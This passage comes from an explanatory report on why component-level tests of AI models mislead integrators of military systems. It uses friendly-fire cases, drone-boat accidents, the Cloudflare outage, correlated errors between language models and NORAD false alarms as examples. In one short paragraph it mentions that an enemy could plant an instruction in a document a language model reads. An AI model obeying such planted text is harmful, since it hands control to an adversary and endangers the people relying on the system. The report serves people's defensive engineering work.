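An opponent can find such a weakness without breaking into a computer. The National Academies committee notes that an opponent can alter the scene in front of the sensors, and can learn a model's limits by presenting it with many inputs and watching how it responds. An opponent can also add decoys, which change the base rate and use up interceptors. Changes that aren't aimed at the model can also cause it to fail. Kroll and Berzins point out that if an enemy develops a new vehicle, a recognition model will not identify it or even flag it as new.

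Opponents can't choose conditions freely, though, because an attack drone still has to fly, carry its explosive and reach the base, and learning a classifier's weaknesses takes time and uses up drones. The integrator therefore needs the miss rate for the worst condition that an opponent can realistically produce. The average miss rate in a test gives only a lower limit for that figure, since the rate in the worst tested condition can't be below the average. Kroll and Berzins suggest monitoring whether the assumptions behind a safety argument still hold, and preparing tactics and backup systems for when an enemy violates those assumptions.

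### When a better part makes a worse system

Replacing one model with a more accurate one can reduce the performance of the whole system. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with models of the kind a self-driving car might use. The first model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates *disparity*, which is how far each point shifts between the two images. Near objects shift much more than distant ones, so simple geometry can turn the estimates into a three-dimensional cloud of points. A second model searches this cloud and the images for cars, and a third searches them for pedestrians.

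The researchers compared two versions of the disparity model. On a standard collection of driving scenes, the better version cut the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. They trained new car and pedestrian detectors for each version, so outdated settings could not explain any difference in the detectors' scores. They tested two designs of each detector and scored each design in two ways. The better disparity model led to a worse score in seven of the eight comparisons. One car detector's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100, and one pedestrian detector's fell from 34.4 to 27.6. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. Chance could explain the drop of about one point, but is less likely to explain the drop of nearly seven.

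Distance probably explains the result for cars. The version with the lower average error made smaller errors within 20 metres but larger ones beyond that, where most of the cars were, so its better average did not help the car detector.

The result for pedestrians is stranger, because the scoring covered only people within 20 metres, where the disparity estimates had improved. But the detector's training images included distant pedestrians, whose points had become noisier. Wu and colleagues think this noise made it harder for the detector to learn the shape of a person. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the more accurate disparity model helped, and the score rose from 30.5 to 34.2. Testing the disparity model alone could not have revealed the problem, because it lay in the choice of training images for the detector.

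With perfect distance data, the first car detector scored 68.1, so large improvements in a component can still raise the combined system's score. The study shows that a small gain in a component's average performance does not necessarily do so.

An earlier study, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), measured the effect of improving each part in turn of software that writes captions for photographs. One model lists words for what it detects in the picture. A language model that never sees the picture turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a third model chooses the best. The researchers paid people online to correct each part's output for 1,000 images, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Other workers judged the final captions.

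| What people corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Words for activities | 57.1% |
| Words for objects | 69.1% |
| All detected words | 68.0% |
| The language model's captions | 59.3% |
| The final choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the activity words made the result slightly worse. The difference is only seven images in 1,000 and could be chance, but it is surprising that human corrections brought no gain. The language model often could not build a sensible sentence from the right words, and produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office". In one case, the first model had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed that word, the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely, and the new caption described a person instead. The system's designers had expected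 improvements to the first model to help most, but the largest gain came from improving the last one.

Nushi and colleagues explain that later parts of a system often become tuned to the errors of earlier ones. This could easily happen at the invented base. Suppose the old classifier's scores are too high, about 0.70 for birds and 0.95 for hostile drones. The integrator notices this in trials and sets the tracker to ignore anything below 0.90. The developer then delivers a better classifier, which separates the two far more clearly, giving birds 0.20 and hostile drones 0.85. The tracker now ignores every hostile drone because 0.85 is below its threshold.

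Resetting the threshold would fix that fault, but some losses remain even after every later part has adapted. Wu and colleagues describe a model that combines the answers of two others. If those two make different mistakes, their disagreements provide useful information. Replacing one with an "improved" version that always agrees with the other removes this information, and the combined answer can get worse. Operators also adapt to a model's errors, so an update can disrupt the habits they have formed.

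Small changes that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. *MedForge-RSI*, a 2026 preprint, describes software that detects fake medical images and revises itself in rounds. One version accepted seven changes in a single round, each safe on its own, but together they reversed the balance between its two kinds of error. It then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds did not restore the earlier balance.

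### Language models and their surroundings

A language model's score depends heavily on the parts around it, because they supply most of its input. Along with an officer's question, the model may receive the integrator's standing instructions, documents retrieved by a search program, and results from other software tools. A benchmark fixes all of these inputs in one configuration. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that a model's behaviour varies with the prompt, and that its risks change with further training, the software built around it and the setting where people use it.

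In a hypothetical case, a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it has the right document and 20% when it does not. The developer's test always supplies the right document, so the model scores 90%. At the base, the search program finds the right document 70% of the time, so the system answers 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% of questions correctly with the same model. The rest of the system can also raise a score, for instance if the model can use a calculator for arithmetic, so the developer's figure may be too low as well as too high.

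Lee and colleagues also point out that the company that maintains a model may update it outside the control of the organisations that build on it, so a test score can go out of date even if the integrator has changed nothing.

### What component tests establish

Component tests are still useful, and every calculation above started from a component's score. The 32% figure uses the detection and false-alarm rates, and the retrieval example uses the model's score with and without the right document. Component tests can also cover far more cases than trials of a whole system. A computer can run a classifier on 100,000 stored images overnight, but a base can't stage that many drone attacks. When a system fails, component tests also help to find the part responsible.

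A well-run component test measures the error rate of one version of the model on a particular set of examples, with inputs prepared in one way. If the examples are a random sample from a wider set of situations, the result also applies to that set, within a statistical margin of error. Applying it to any other set requires a separate argument that the two sets are alike in the ways that affect the model's performance. Kroll and Berzins warn that even tests on examples held back from training tend to overestimate performance in the field.

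A low score is also informative, but it does not always rule a model out, because other parts of the system may make up for its weakness. A classifier that misses half of all drones could still be useful alongside a radar that detects the ones it misses.

The NGA has begun to make component testing more formal. MeriTalk reports that the agency now accredits individual models against set criteria for accuracy, reliability and security, and records the results on a standard "model card". At the time of the report, it had accredited two models, one of them in its own Maven programme. The card gives the integrator a documented starting point, but it remains valid only while the model receives the kind of input that the agency tested, and a software update to the camera can change that input.

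## Failures at the interfaces between parts

An *interface failure* happens when each part behaves as designed, but the data, control or responsibility passing between them goes missing, arrives late or is malformed. It also happens when the receiving part misreads what arrives, or relies on it for something it does not provide. For example, when a camera update disrupts a classifier, both the camera and the classifier may be working as their makers intended.

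Suppose part i guarantees Gᵢ and part j assumes Aⱼ. An interface failure occurs when Gᵢ is true but Aⱼ is false. A test of part i alone can confirm Gᵢ, and a test of part j alone takes Aⱼ for granted, so neither test reveals the problem.

The hypothetical counter-drone system has six parts and at least eight interfaces, counting each part's inputs and outputs. Every part has a supplier, but nobody owns an interface unless the integrator appoints someone. A system with n parts can have up to n(n − 1) one-way interfaces, so going from six parts to twelve raises the maximum from 30 to 132.

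### Five kinds of failure

| Kind | What goes wrong | Invented example at the base |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Information exists but never reaches the part that needs it | Air traffic staff expect a medical helicopter, but nobody has linked their schedule to the operator's display |
| Format or size | The receiving part cannot process what arrives | After an update the camera sends larger images, and the classifier rejects them |
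| Meaning | The receiving part misreads a well-formed message | The classifier sends a score of 0.9, and the tracker treats it as a 90% chance that the object is hostile |
| Timing | A correct message arrives too late or in the wrong order | The display shows where the helicopter was 20 seconds ago |
| Authority and responsibility | Two parts both act, or each leaves the action to the other | The operator expects air traffic staff to call off an interception, and they expect the operator to do it |

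Format failures are often the easiest to notice, because software tends to stop or report an error, but a missing connection can go unnoticed for years. For example, a database that nobody has linked to newer records keeps supplying old ones, which may be how a school at Minab became a target.

A message can pass every check on its form and still be misinterpreted. The leg signal on Mars Polar Lander was valid, but the software took it for a landing. Such mistakes usually concern which object a message describes, how old the information is, or how sure the sender was. The age of the information matters more when objects move fast. A helicopter flying at 60 metres a second is 1.2 kilometres from its displayed position if that position is 20 seconds old. Small timing errors can also build up inside a system. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) cites the Patriot missile battery that lost tracking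 precision during long continuous operation in the 1991 Gulf War and failed to stop a missile that killed 28 US soldiers.

### USS Vincennes and the airliner

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the US cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed everyone on board. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks, displays and weapons. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* lists the Aegis user interface among the causes people have cited, along with stress, timing and confusion. Wills, a commentator, told American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought they saw an F-14 fighter descending to attack their ship.

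On that account, the radar detected a real aircraft and the missile system hit the target the crew had chosen. The mistake was to assume that people under pressure would read the aircraft's identity and movement correctly from the display.

Two design details could easily cause mistakes at the invented base, even when every number on the screen is correct. Suppose the tracker calls an attack drone track 17, then renumbers it 23 after a brief loss of contact and gives 17 to a hobbyist's drone elsewhere. An officer who remembers the old number and asks what track 17 is doing will get a correct answer about the hobbyist's drone. Or suppose the display shows only each object's current height. An operator who reads 140 metres has to remember the previous reading to know whether the object is climbing or diving, while watching several others.

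No trained model was involved in misidentifying the airliner, so *Vincennes* is evidence about AI only by analogy. But the analogy is close, because a person reads a label on a screen the same way whether a model or a fixed rule produced it.

### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

Thirty-six years later, the crew of another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake with much newer equipment. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets approaching the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The Navy's investigation, described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet without firing on it. The crew had mistaken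 the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni force that the carrier's aircraft had bombed that evening.

A warship has several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft. An Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system sends a coded radio signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies. Aircraft also report their position and identity over Link 16, a military data network. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent IFF faults: some returns on the display were stale, replies in Mode 5 (a secure military version of IFF) did not appear, and some returns did not match the CEC picture. Link 16 was also unreliable, and had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.

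The most serious problem was that a missing IFF reply did not prove that a contact was hostile. A hostile missile does not reply to an IFF signal, but a ship's crew also sees no reply if a friendly jet responds and the ship's own equipment fails to show it. The crew can tell the two cases apart only if they know that the equipment is working. According to TWZ, the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system had failed. Air Force Times quotes the investigators on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, and reports that the ship's system labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

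*Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes a safeguard against firing on friendly forces. Before a ship or aircraft fires, it can send a final question that can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. The safeguard works only if that reply reaches the person deciding whether to shoot.

*Gettysburg* is only partly an interface failure, because faulty equipment played a large part. The radar tracked real aircraft, and the jets were where friendly jets would be, but the recognition equipment did not work as designed. However, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF "interoperability" problem affected more than the cruisers and that the Navy was fixing it in software. That suggests a fault in how systems exchanged data, not just faulty equipment on one ship. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

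Information also failed to pass between people. *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. The plan for defending the carrier's aircraft did not reach every unit. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, which made the mistake on their screens more believable.

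The people responsible for stopping the fire then failed as well. The Navy's codeword for possible friendly fire is "Bittersweet", but the radio call was "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The investigation found that the admiral in command should have prevented the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). That would have been difficult, since the two launches were only about a minute apart.

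The Navy attributes the shootdown mainly to human failures. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" and poor cohesion, and does not mention IFF. The investigation itself found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but it also listed the ship's defective equipment among the circumstances. These findings are compatible because other information could have made up for a bad IFF picture, but people had much less reason to look for it while they believed the picture was good.

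The published findings do not identify an AI model as a cause, so this too is evidence by analogy. A classifier on the same ship would have received the same radar track with no friendly reply. Unless it also received data on whether the IFF system was working, it could have mislabelled the track for the same reason.

### Drone boats that stopped, or didn't

The US Navy's 2025 trials of autonomous boats come closer to AI, but the public evidence is thinner. In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* repeats the Journal's count of over a dozen idled boats. Personnel were towing boats to shore until 9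 the next morning. Four sailors raised warnings in a follow-up report, while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that critics were looking for ways to knock down a company disrupting their industry.

A boat that stops when it gets an instruction it cannot accept may be doing exactly what its designers wanted, much like a faulty railway signal turning red. But a stopped train stays on its track, while a stopped boat can drift and become an obstacle to nearby traffic. The May failure created a potential hazard for other vessels in the exercise because the assumption that stopping is safe had held for the single boat but not for the group.

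In a separate test off California in July, a boat stalled and another one hit it. Reuters obtained videos of the collision between the boats, built by Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, and reported that officials were trying to fix a software glitch when the second boat struck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat riding over the other's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course. The failure was a missing connection if the moving boat's software had no information about the stalled boat, or a timing failure if it had an old position or course. Neither the Navy nor the two builders would tell Reuters what had happened.

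A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor. The plan was to keep the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy off during the tow, according to an extract from Manson's book in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The towed vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* says the drone had reportedly received an inadvertent command. If so, the receiving part may have worked correctly, and the failure was in assuming that nothing else could command a boat under tow. A stricter interface would make a towed boat accept "stop" commands but reject "go" commands until the towing captain released it.

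The explanation for these two accidents comes largely from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that both involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. Both cases involve autonomous systems, but nothing published shows that a trained model made an error, and ordinary programmed controls can also steer a boat or fail to stop it.

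### A file that was too long

The best-documented case comes from civilian infrastructure. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model's input includes a file listing its *features*, the traits it uses to make a prediction. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and other software quickly sent it to every machine in the network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of attack.

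On 18 November 2025, as Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day, engineers changed the database's permissions to let users see details of some tables they could already use. The query asked for the columns of a particular table without naming the database it wanted. After the change it also returned columns from a second database, which filled the feature file with duplicates. The program that read the file had a limit of 200 features, because it reserved memory in advance. The model normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the program crashed. (Cloudflare also says that the file doubled in size, which on its own would not take 60 features past 200.)

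The database returned accurate information about the tables, the query ran as written, the distribution software delivered the file promptly, and the limit kept the program from using too much memory. The broken assumption was that a file from inside the company would keep its usual contents and size. Cloudflare's remedies included checking its own configuration files as strictly as user input.

Finding the cause took hours. Engineers had changed only part of the database at first, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare suspected an attack, especially when its status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence. Main traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began.

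Cloudflare was running two versions of the software that handles requests. The newer one returned error pages, which people noticed. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. The second kind of failure is more worrying in a defence system, because a zero looks like a real score even when the software hasn't calculated one. If the classifier at the invented base sent a zero whenever it crashed, the tracker could treat it as "certainly not hostile" and let an attack through without raising an alarm.

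Cloudflare already checked the file's size against a limit, but it lacked a good response when a file failed the check. It could have continued with the last file that had worked, much as the engineers eventually did to restore service. On 5 December, a second outage affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. *Code Orange: Fail Small* (2025) is the company's plan to prevent further outages.

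Unlike the cases of the two cruisers, this one involved a machine-learning model in direct use. The program failed while loading the model's input, so better predictions would not have prevented the outage.

### Why free text is a weak interface

Cloudflare's file at least had rows that a program could count. Language models mostly pass on ordinary sentences, and those give the next part of the system much less to check. Suppose the invented base adds a language model that turns the tracker's data into reports, and it writes:

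> A probable hostile drone was seen north of the base about ten minutes ago, heading south.

An officer can understand a model's written report at once, but a program that has to act on it can't reliably determine what the words refer to. In most software interfaces, every value has a *type*, a rule for what it may contain, so a program can reject a height of "north" or a time of 27:00. Sentences have no types, so the program can't check them this way. "Ten minutes ago" depends on when the model wrote it, and "the base" might mean a different base if somebody forwards the report. To extract a position or time, the integrator may need another language model, which can make its own mistakes.

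"Probable" is no better, because it might reflect a score in the tracker's data, or the model might have used the word because it is common in such reports. Asking for a percentage does not solve this, because the model produces "90% confident" in the same way as the rest of the sentence. The number is useful only if somebody has checked that such answers are right about 90% of the time for that task and under those conditions.

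A language model's summary can hide where its information came from. If one camera saw a drone and two units reported the camera's alarm, the summary can easily turn this into three sightings. An old report rewritten in the present tense looks current. Language models also create a security problem because they receive instructions and data as text in the same input. An enemy could plant an instruction in a document the model reads, and the model might follow it.

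Developers can make a model fill in a form instead of writing freely, and software can then reject any answer with the wrong format. This prevents many crashes, but the contents can still be false. If the form requires a time of observation and the source gives none, the model may invent one. Allowing "not stated" as an answer helps. It is safer still to have ordinary software copy important values, such as the time, position and track number, straight from the tracker, and have the model write only the explanation beside them. People still get a readable report.

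### A stricter interface for the classifier

So far, the hypothetical classifier has sent the tracker only "hostile" or "not hostile". The integrator could require it to send the following message every second for each track, even when nothing has changed. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 3 | The tracker can refuse a format it was not built for |
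| Message number | 88412 | A gap in the numbers reveals a lost message |
| Track identity | 7 October, 0417 | The system never gives this number to another object |
| Time of latest image | 14:03:10.2 UTC | Shows the age of the evidence, however late the message arrives |
| Valid until | 14:03:12.2 UTC | Stops an old label from staying on the screen |
| Label | Hostile | The other choices are "not hostile", "cannot tell" and "fault" |
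| Strength of evidence | 47.5 | Lets the base take account of how rare attacks are |
| Conditions | Daylight, rain, 900 m; tested | Warns when the model is outside the conditions of its test |
| Inputs used | Camera 2, radar 1 | Shows when two reports depend on the same sensor |
| Model version | 4.1 | Links the label to the right test results |
| Permitted use | Alert the operator | Prevents another program from treating the label as an order to fire |

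The strength of evidence replaces the score that the tracker might mistake for a probability. It is a *likelihood ratio*, which says how many times more often the classifier gives this label to hostile objects than to harmless ones. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the ratio for an alarm is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. The base multiplies this by its own odds:

odds after the alarm = 47.5 × odds before the alarm.

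On a typical day, the odds are 10 to 990 before an alarm and about 0.48 to 1 after it, which is the 32% chance calculated earlier. In a raid, the base changes only its own starting odds and can still use the same message. A ready-made probability would be wrong whenever the threat changed. The ratio can also change, for instance in fog, so the message needs the field for conditions too.

A label that marks a drone as hostile expires after two seconds because the tracker may swap two objects that cross in the sky and attach the label to the wrong one. The limit makes the classifier keep confirming the match, and it is long enough that one lost message does not make the label flicker on and off.

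The integrator has to decide what the tracker does when a message is late, missing or malformed. If it simply stopped, as the boats did, the base would have no defence. If it assumed "not hostile", it would repeat the error of the bot score of zero. A better rule is to keep following the object, show "no current identification" in its own colour, and tell the operator that the classifier has stopped responding. During a long fault, the operator would have to examine every track without help, which might be impossible in a raid. The base would therefore also need extra people or a second way to identify drones.

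Strictness has other drawbacks. The suppliers must agree on every new field and could get it wrong, and an update to one part may have to wait for the others. The tracker also can't verify most of a message's contents. If the base's shared clock runs a minute slow, the camera will put the wrong time on every image, the tracker will compare it with the same wrong clock, and every message will pass the check.

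## When safeguards fail together

The tracker's check fails because the camera and the tracker both rely on the slow clock. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which two or more parts or checks fail for the same reason. Such failures are the main weakness of *redundancy*, the practice of giving a system more than one part that can do the same job, or more than one check on the same decision, so that it can survive the failure of one.

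The case for redundancy rests on multiplication. If two checks each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. The general rule, which also covers linked failures, is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If whatever stops check A always stops check B too, the last term is 1, and adding B has gained nothing.

### A second classifier for the base

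Suppose the integrator of the invented counter-drone system adds a second classifier from another developer, with the same 2% false-alarm rate, and sounds the alarm only when both classifiers label a track hostile. With one classifier, the base had 19.8 false alarms a day from its 990 harmless tracks. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, both mislabel about 0.4 harmless tracks a day (990 × 0.02²).

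The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to drop the assumption of independence. A share β of each classifier's failures has a cause that strikes both at once, and the rest are independent. If each fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Invented arrangement | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 19.8 | 32% |
| Two, independent (β = 0) | 0.4 | 96% |
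| Two, β = 0.1 | 2.3 | 80% |
| Two, β = 0.5 | 10 | 47% |

(The last column assumes that the two classifiers miss hostile drones independently.)

Even if only a tenth of the failures are shared (β = 0.1), the base gets nearly six times as many false alarms as the integrator expected. Adding a third classifier reduces the false alarms only from 2.3 a day to 2.0, because the shared failures affect it too. If the three classifiers failed independently, they would all be wrong together about once in four months.

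Requiring both classifiers to agree also makes the system miss more hostile drones. Each classifier misses 5% of them, and the pair misses almost 10% if their misses are independent, since either one can block the alarm. The integrator could instead set the alarm to sound when either classifier flags a track as hostile. The pair would then miss only one hostile drone in 400 but produce 39 false alarms a day.

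To estimate β, the integrator has to run both classifiers on the same tracks and count the errors they share, because β cannot be calculated from the two developers' separate test reports. If each classifier wrongly flags 200 of 10,000 harmless tracks, and 100 of those are the same tracks, β is about one half. That estimate holds only for the conditions of the test, and an enemy can look for a decoy that both classifiers misclassify.

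### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers have their own form of redundancy, *N-version programming*, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces to 1978. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. This works if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using a task much like the base's. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers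 then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such tests would be expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, those two programs would probably never have failed together.

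Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed both mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, since the specification was clear.

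The experiment was limited to one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. The researchers also counted a program as failing a test if any of 241 results, most of them intermediate steps, was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail the same test with different wrong answers, which a comparison might expose. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the multiplication predicts.

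One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which can cause joint failures even when the programs have no fault in common. Suppose all the false alarms at the base come from 99 difficult tracks a day, perhaps large birds flying straight, and each classifier wrongly flags 20% of them. Each classifier's overall false-alarm rate is still 2%. Even if the classifiers err independently on each bird, both are wrong on 99 × 0.2² ≈ 4 tracks a day, ten times the original estimate.

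Cost used to discourage people from writing many versions of a program. Language models have made code so cheap that people have begun to experiment with this approach again, as Shape of Code reports. If one model writes all the versions, they may vary less than the students' programs did.

### Models from different vendors

Using models from several companies helps avoid shared errors only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer, among the questions that both got wrong.

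On the smaller leaderboard the average was 60%, while picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the larger one, where most questions had ten choices, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well the CV matched the job in 1,800 pairings, and the models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

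A shared vendor explained little of the overlap in models' errors. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and about 7 on the larger one. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the best model from each vendor may therefore get less variety than the number of vendors suggests. In the most extreme case that Kim and colleagues highlight, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

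Some of the agreement may be harmless. A question can have only one plausible wrong answer, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will be marked wrong for agreeing on the correct answer. The 60% is also not a value of β, because it does not measure how often both models are wrong. Models that recognise drones may not share their errors to the same degree as models that answer exam questions.

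Still, the result matters to an officer who asks two language models the same question and treats disagreement as a warning. At the rate on the smaller leaderboard, the models would give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, and the officer would get no warning. Using one model to grade another has the same flaw. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson objected to a similar shortcut in the 1980s, when some engineers proposed testing two programs by checking only that their outputs matched.

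Buying from several vendors still protects the armed forces against an outage, a price rise or a contract dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. To protect against wrong answers, the armed forces have to measure how often the models get the same cases wrong on their own task. They may find that a slightly weaker model that makes different errors is the better second check.

### When another safeguard makes things worse

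Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studies nuclear accidents, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra safeguard can reduce safety. He was writing about the rush to post more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Extra safeguards add complexity, which can hide new ways for everything to fail at once. They dilute responsibility, because each person expects somebody else to catch the problem. They can also make people feel protected and so encourage them to take greater risks.

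All of this could happen at the invented base. The second classifier needs software to compare the two labels, and a fault in that software now stops both. Each developer may put less effort into a rare kind of false alarm, assuming the other classifier will catch it. The greatest danger is probably that people take more risks. Suppose that with one classifier, an operator with binoculars caught 19 of every 20 false alarms, so that the base fired at about one harmless object a day. The commander then reads that two classifiers will be wrong together only 0.4 times a day, and lets the interceptor launch without the operator's check. If β is really 0.5, the second classifier removes half of the false alarms, but without the operator the base now fires at ten harmless objects a day.

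Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted Sagan's reasoning and added, for example, that more guards could weaken each guard's sense of being a valued member of a team. Interviews provided some evidence that such effects had already appeared at some US plants. But he pointed out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards would fail to improve security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, though a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions.

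The usual engineering reply to Sagan is *defence in depth*, several layers of protection arranged so that no single failure can cause an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply it to AI in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They would treat every AI model as an untrusted black box and have something outside the model check it while it runs. The checker should differ from the model and be demonstrably more reliable, and where possible it should be conventional software that engineers fully understand. They concede that a checker that has to recognise objects may need AI itself. They also want designers to consider failures that come from complexity, which was Sagan's concern. This answers Sagan only in part, because an integrator learns what kind of layer to add, but someone still has to make sure that people do not take more risks in response to the added protection.

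### False attacks on the screens at NORAD

The US missile warning system has two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, calls this an important cross-check for ambiguous data. Computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, combined the readings and sent the results to other command posts.

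On 9 November 1979, screens at four command posts showed an all-out Soviet attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), written by Congress's auditors, explains that simulated attack data had accidentally entered NORAD's live computers, so all four screens showed the same error. Because the warning appeared in all four places, it did not look like a local fault, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars within minutes, found no sign of an attack, and cancelled the alert.

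The next false alarm came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random. The screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. According to *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), the defence secretary's memo to President Carter, NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and stayed clear, so NORAD could not see what it was sending out.

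Officers soon concluded that the attack was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. In 1979, by contrast, the screens had agreed, which made the false attack more convincing, although their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single screen.

The cross-check did not stop bomber crews from starting their engines, because the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert them on any indication of an attack. NORAD added software to catch the fault if it recurred, but when it did on 6 June, the software did not catch it in time, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. It also changed the format of the line tests and installed a screen that showed its outgoing messages. Under most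 conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the crews.

Hart and Goldwater thought the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the machine's error. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Sagan was less reassured and argued that the same false alarm could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. During a test, the sensors would have detected real missiles while the screens were showing imaginary ones.

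### Making two checks independent

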